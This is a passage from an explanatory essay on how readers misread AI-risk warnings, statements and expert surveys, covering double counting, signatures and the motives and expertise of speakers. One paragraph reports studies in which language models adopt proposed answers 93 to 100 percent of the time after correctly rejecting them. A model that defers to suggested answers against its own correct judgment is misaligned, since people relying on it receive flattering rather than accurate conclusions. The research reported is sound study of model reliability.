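Researchers could test for double counting by giving some readers one article about a poll and others three articles about the same poll, then asking for their estimates and how sure they are. If the second group were only slightly more confident, they would not be double counting, because the extra articles are a further check on the reporting. Readers should not be told that the articles share a source, since people double count less when they know this.

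Some readers now leave combining reports to a language model, but in tests from 2026, models varied widely in how they handled repeated evidence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented disputes in which reports came either from independent observations or from a single one. This difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but those of the newer GPT-6 Sol by less than one. Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models in 2,976 invented cases with exact correct answers, each with two sources that made three reports apiece. It helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports from a source were pure copies and hurt it when they erred independently. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the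 instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct ones because they discarded real evidence. Models also don't always use what they recognise. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that on some logic problems models adopted proposed answers 93 to 100 percent of the time after correctly rejecting them in a separate check. These tests used artificial problems, so they don't measure how well a chatbot summarises the debate about AI risk, but they do mean that a reader can't assume it has discounted the repetitions.

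### Reading a signature as a full opinion

A signature is a yes-or-no action, like a diner's choice of restaurant, so it shows only that the signatory's view lies on one side of some threshold. The 2023 statement gives no probability. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance could reasonably call reducing the risk a global priority, and so could someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain.

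AI Impacts' survey gives an idea of how widely the signatories of a joint statement may differ. In its latest round, a quarter of respondents put the chance of disaster at 1 percent or less, half put it at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. If everyone who gave more than 1 percent signed a statement like the one of 2023, about three quarters of respondents would sign, but only about a third of those signatories would put the chance at 25 percent or more. A reader who assumed that signatories expect a disaster would be wrong about most of them.

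Many respondents were also both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68 percent thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but according to AI Impacts, nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A person's view about risk also does not determine their view about policy. In the 2024 round, 34 percent of respondents were most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34 percent if it developed more slowly, and 29 percent if it continued at its current speed. Readers could not infer these answers from a signature on the 2023 statement, which does not mention speed.

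The five experts in the International Business Times Australia article likewise disagree about the odds. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but said nobody knows how to estimate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects percentages and argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. A headline saying that they all warn of extinction combines two very different beliefs.

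Reading a signature this way tends to make beliefs about other people too extreme. Signers seem more alarmed than they are, and non-signers may seem to deny the risk. In theoretical models, naive observers make a similar mistake when they see everyone choose the same project and conclude that it must be far better than the alternative. The experimental evidence is weaker than for double counting because subjects in the laboratory games did not have to judge from a signature how strongly someone held a belief.

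Researchers could check for this error fairly easily by asking signatories for their probabilities in private and asking readers to guess the distribution of the answers. Readers whose guesses matched it would have avoided the error, even if they disagreed with the signatories.

### Misjudging why people speak

People may warn about AI because it makes their company look powerful, keep quiet to protect a career, or exaggerate to protest against an employer. Some of these motives lead people to overstate their concern and others to understate it, and outsiders know little about how strong any of them is.

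The September warnings show how hard this is to judge. Coxon said that what he wrote was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers use moderate words with the press but express fear in private. If he is right, a reader who discounts every warning from an AI company as advertising corrects in the wrong direction. But his evidence comes from private conversations that outsiders can't check.

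Palisade's interviews raise the same problem. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. That is a plausible reason to stay, but it could also be a justification for keeping a job he already has, and a viewer can't easily tell which it is.

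Surveys give a little evidence against the idea that concern about AI risk is mostly marketing. If it were, people in industry should report concern and academics should not. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, both groups gave median probabilities of at least 5 percent for extinction or a similar outcome. The answers could still be distorted, because academics also have reasons to make their subject sound important, and some respondents may give high figures as a protest. But AI Impacts asks about extinction in several ways and gets similar answers, so anyone who exaggerates must do it fairly consistently.

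Some readers distrust the organisers instead. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please funders because it can find funding easily. It also says it spends much of the money on paying respondents, to reduce bias. Readers have to take the funding claim on trust, but the questions have barely changed since 2016, which makes it harder to steer the results from round to round.

In the closest experiment, the one on biased polls, people did not adjust their scepticism to the amount of exaggeration on each question. Readers of warnings about AI may likewise apply one level of suspicion to everything people at AI companies say. This would make them too dismissive of statements that require a sacrifice from the speaker, such as a resignation, and too trusting of statements that benefit the speaker. Overall, this could either raise or lower their belief in the warnings.

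To test whether readers make the error, researchers would need to compare statements by similar people with and without something to gain, such as public interviews and private questionnaires from staff at the same company. A reader who discounted each public statement by about the difference between the two would be judging motives well. Without such comparisons, it is safer to leave the size of the discount open than to assume that every warning is sales talk or that all restraint comes from fear.

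### Overrating and underrating what respondents know

News reports usually call the people in these surveys experts. AI Impacts invites them because they have published research on AI, which is different from being good at predicting how society will change. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 round, one participant doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Another replied that calling them experts didn't imply special knowledge of risk, and that the survey's paper stresses how few respondents had thought at length about the long-term effects.

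Overrating these respondents leads people to treat a rough guess as a measurement. The average of 18 percent looks precise, but a minority with very high estimates pulls it above the median of 10 percent. The answers about dates also shift by 56 years when the wording changes. AI Impacts advises readers to treat its numbers as rough estimates that may call for more careful study.

Readers can underrate them just as easily. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from the spread of the 2024 answers, from 1 percent at the lower quartile to 25 percent at the upper, that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that there is no consensus on a number, but even answers this far apart rule out some positions that a newcomer might hold. As AI Impacts points out, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey refutes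 that even if every individual estimate is poor.

Respondents may also be answering slightly different questions. One commenter under Hanania's article notes that some low estimates surely assume that governments will restrict AI if it becomes dangerous. Such an estimate would be a poor argument against restrictions, however well informed the respondent was.

In urn experiments, subjects gave other people's choices too little weight overall, which suggests that people with some information of their own are more likely to underrate others than to overrate them. It is less clear what happens when readers have hardly any information and the other people are labelled experts. A reader who underrates researchers keeps her belief too close to where it started, while one who overrates them moves too far towards the published number. Underrating can also occur alongside double counting, as it did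 in the laboratory. A reader may learn too little from researchers as a whole and still give too much weight to the few whose names she keeps seeing.

A reader with an accurate view of the respondents would trust them more on some questions than on others. She would rely on them for how the field works, weigh their short-term forecasts by their track record, and become less sure of their predicted dates after learning how question wording affects the answers. If such information did not change a reader's confidence in any of the three, that would suggest she was reacting to the respondents' label.

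Opinions from the staff of leading AI companies are the hardest to interpret. The staff see unreleased systems, so they may know more than the academics who dominate AI Impacts' sample. Portfolio reports that leaders of these companies expect much faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does. Either the leaders know something the experts don't, or they have an interest in predicting fast progress. A reader who settles on one explanation without evidence may misjudge what the leaders know or what motivates them.

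### Dismissing agreement as copying

Some readers treat a run of similar warnings as a single warning. This is tempting with the warnings of September 2026, because so many people spoke within days of Coxon's resignation. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built and researched AI herself, looks to widespread beliefs in the technology world to explain the headlines.

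The claim that a common ideology shapes what people in the AI industry think about extinction is a claim about $r$, the correlation between their errors. If it is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, but it is still evidence, and the ideology does not show that the shared view is false. The same reasoning applies to sceptics who share a training, a political outlook or a dislike of AI companies.

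Coxon's thread affected when people spoke, but it may not have affected what they believed. Zeteo describes the warnings as ones that AI critics had been giving for a long time. If somebody had privately put the risk at 10 percent for years and mentioned it in September because others were doing so, she did not get her estimate from Coxon. A reader would be wrong to discount it completely just because it came after his.

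Respondents to AI Impacts' latest round answered in December 2024, 21 months before the resignation, and could not see one another's replies. Half of them already gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10 percent chance, which is evidence that the concern did not begin with that week's headlines. Older common sources, such as Russell's argument and the earlier survey rounds, could still explain their answers.

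A reader who dismisses all of these opinions keeps the belief she already had. Discounting only one side, as the suspicious watchers in Bohren's model did, is more harmful. If she took every warning for groupthink and every sceptical article for independent thought, or the other way round, her belief would drift towards the side she didn't discount.

The experimental evidence for this error is the thinnest of the five. Subjects often gave others' opinions too little weight, but people can do that because they trust their own information, even if they don't suspect copying. A direct test would show two groups of readers the same opinions, telling one group that people gave them separately and the other that people gave them in turn after reading the earlier ones. If the first group gave the opinions clearly more weight, but the second still gave them some, readers would be treating copying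 as a matter of degree.
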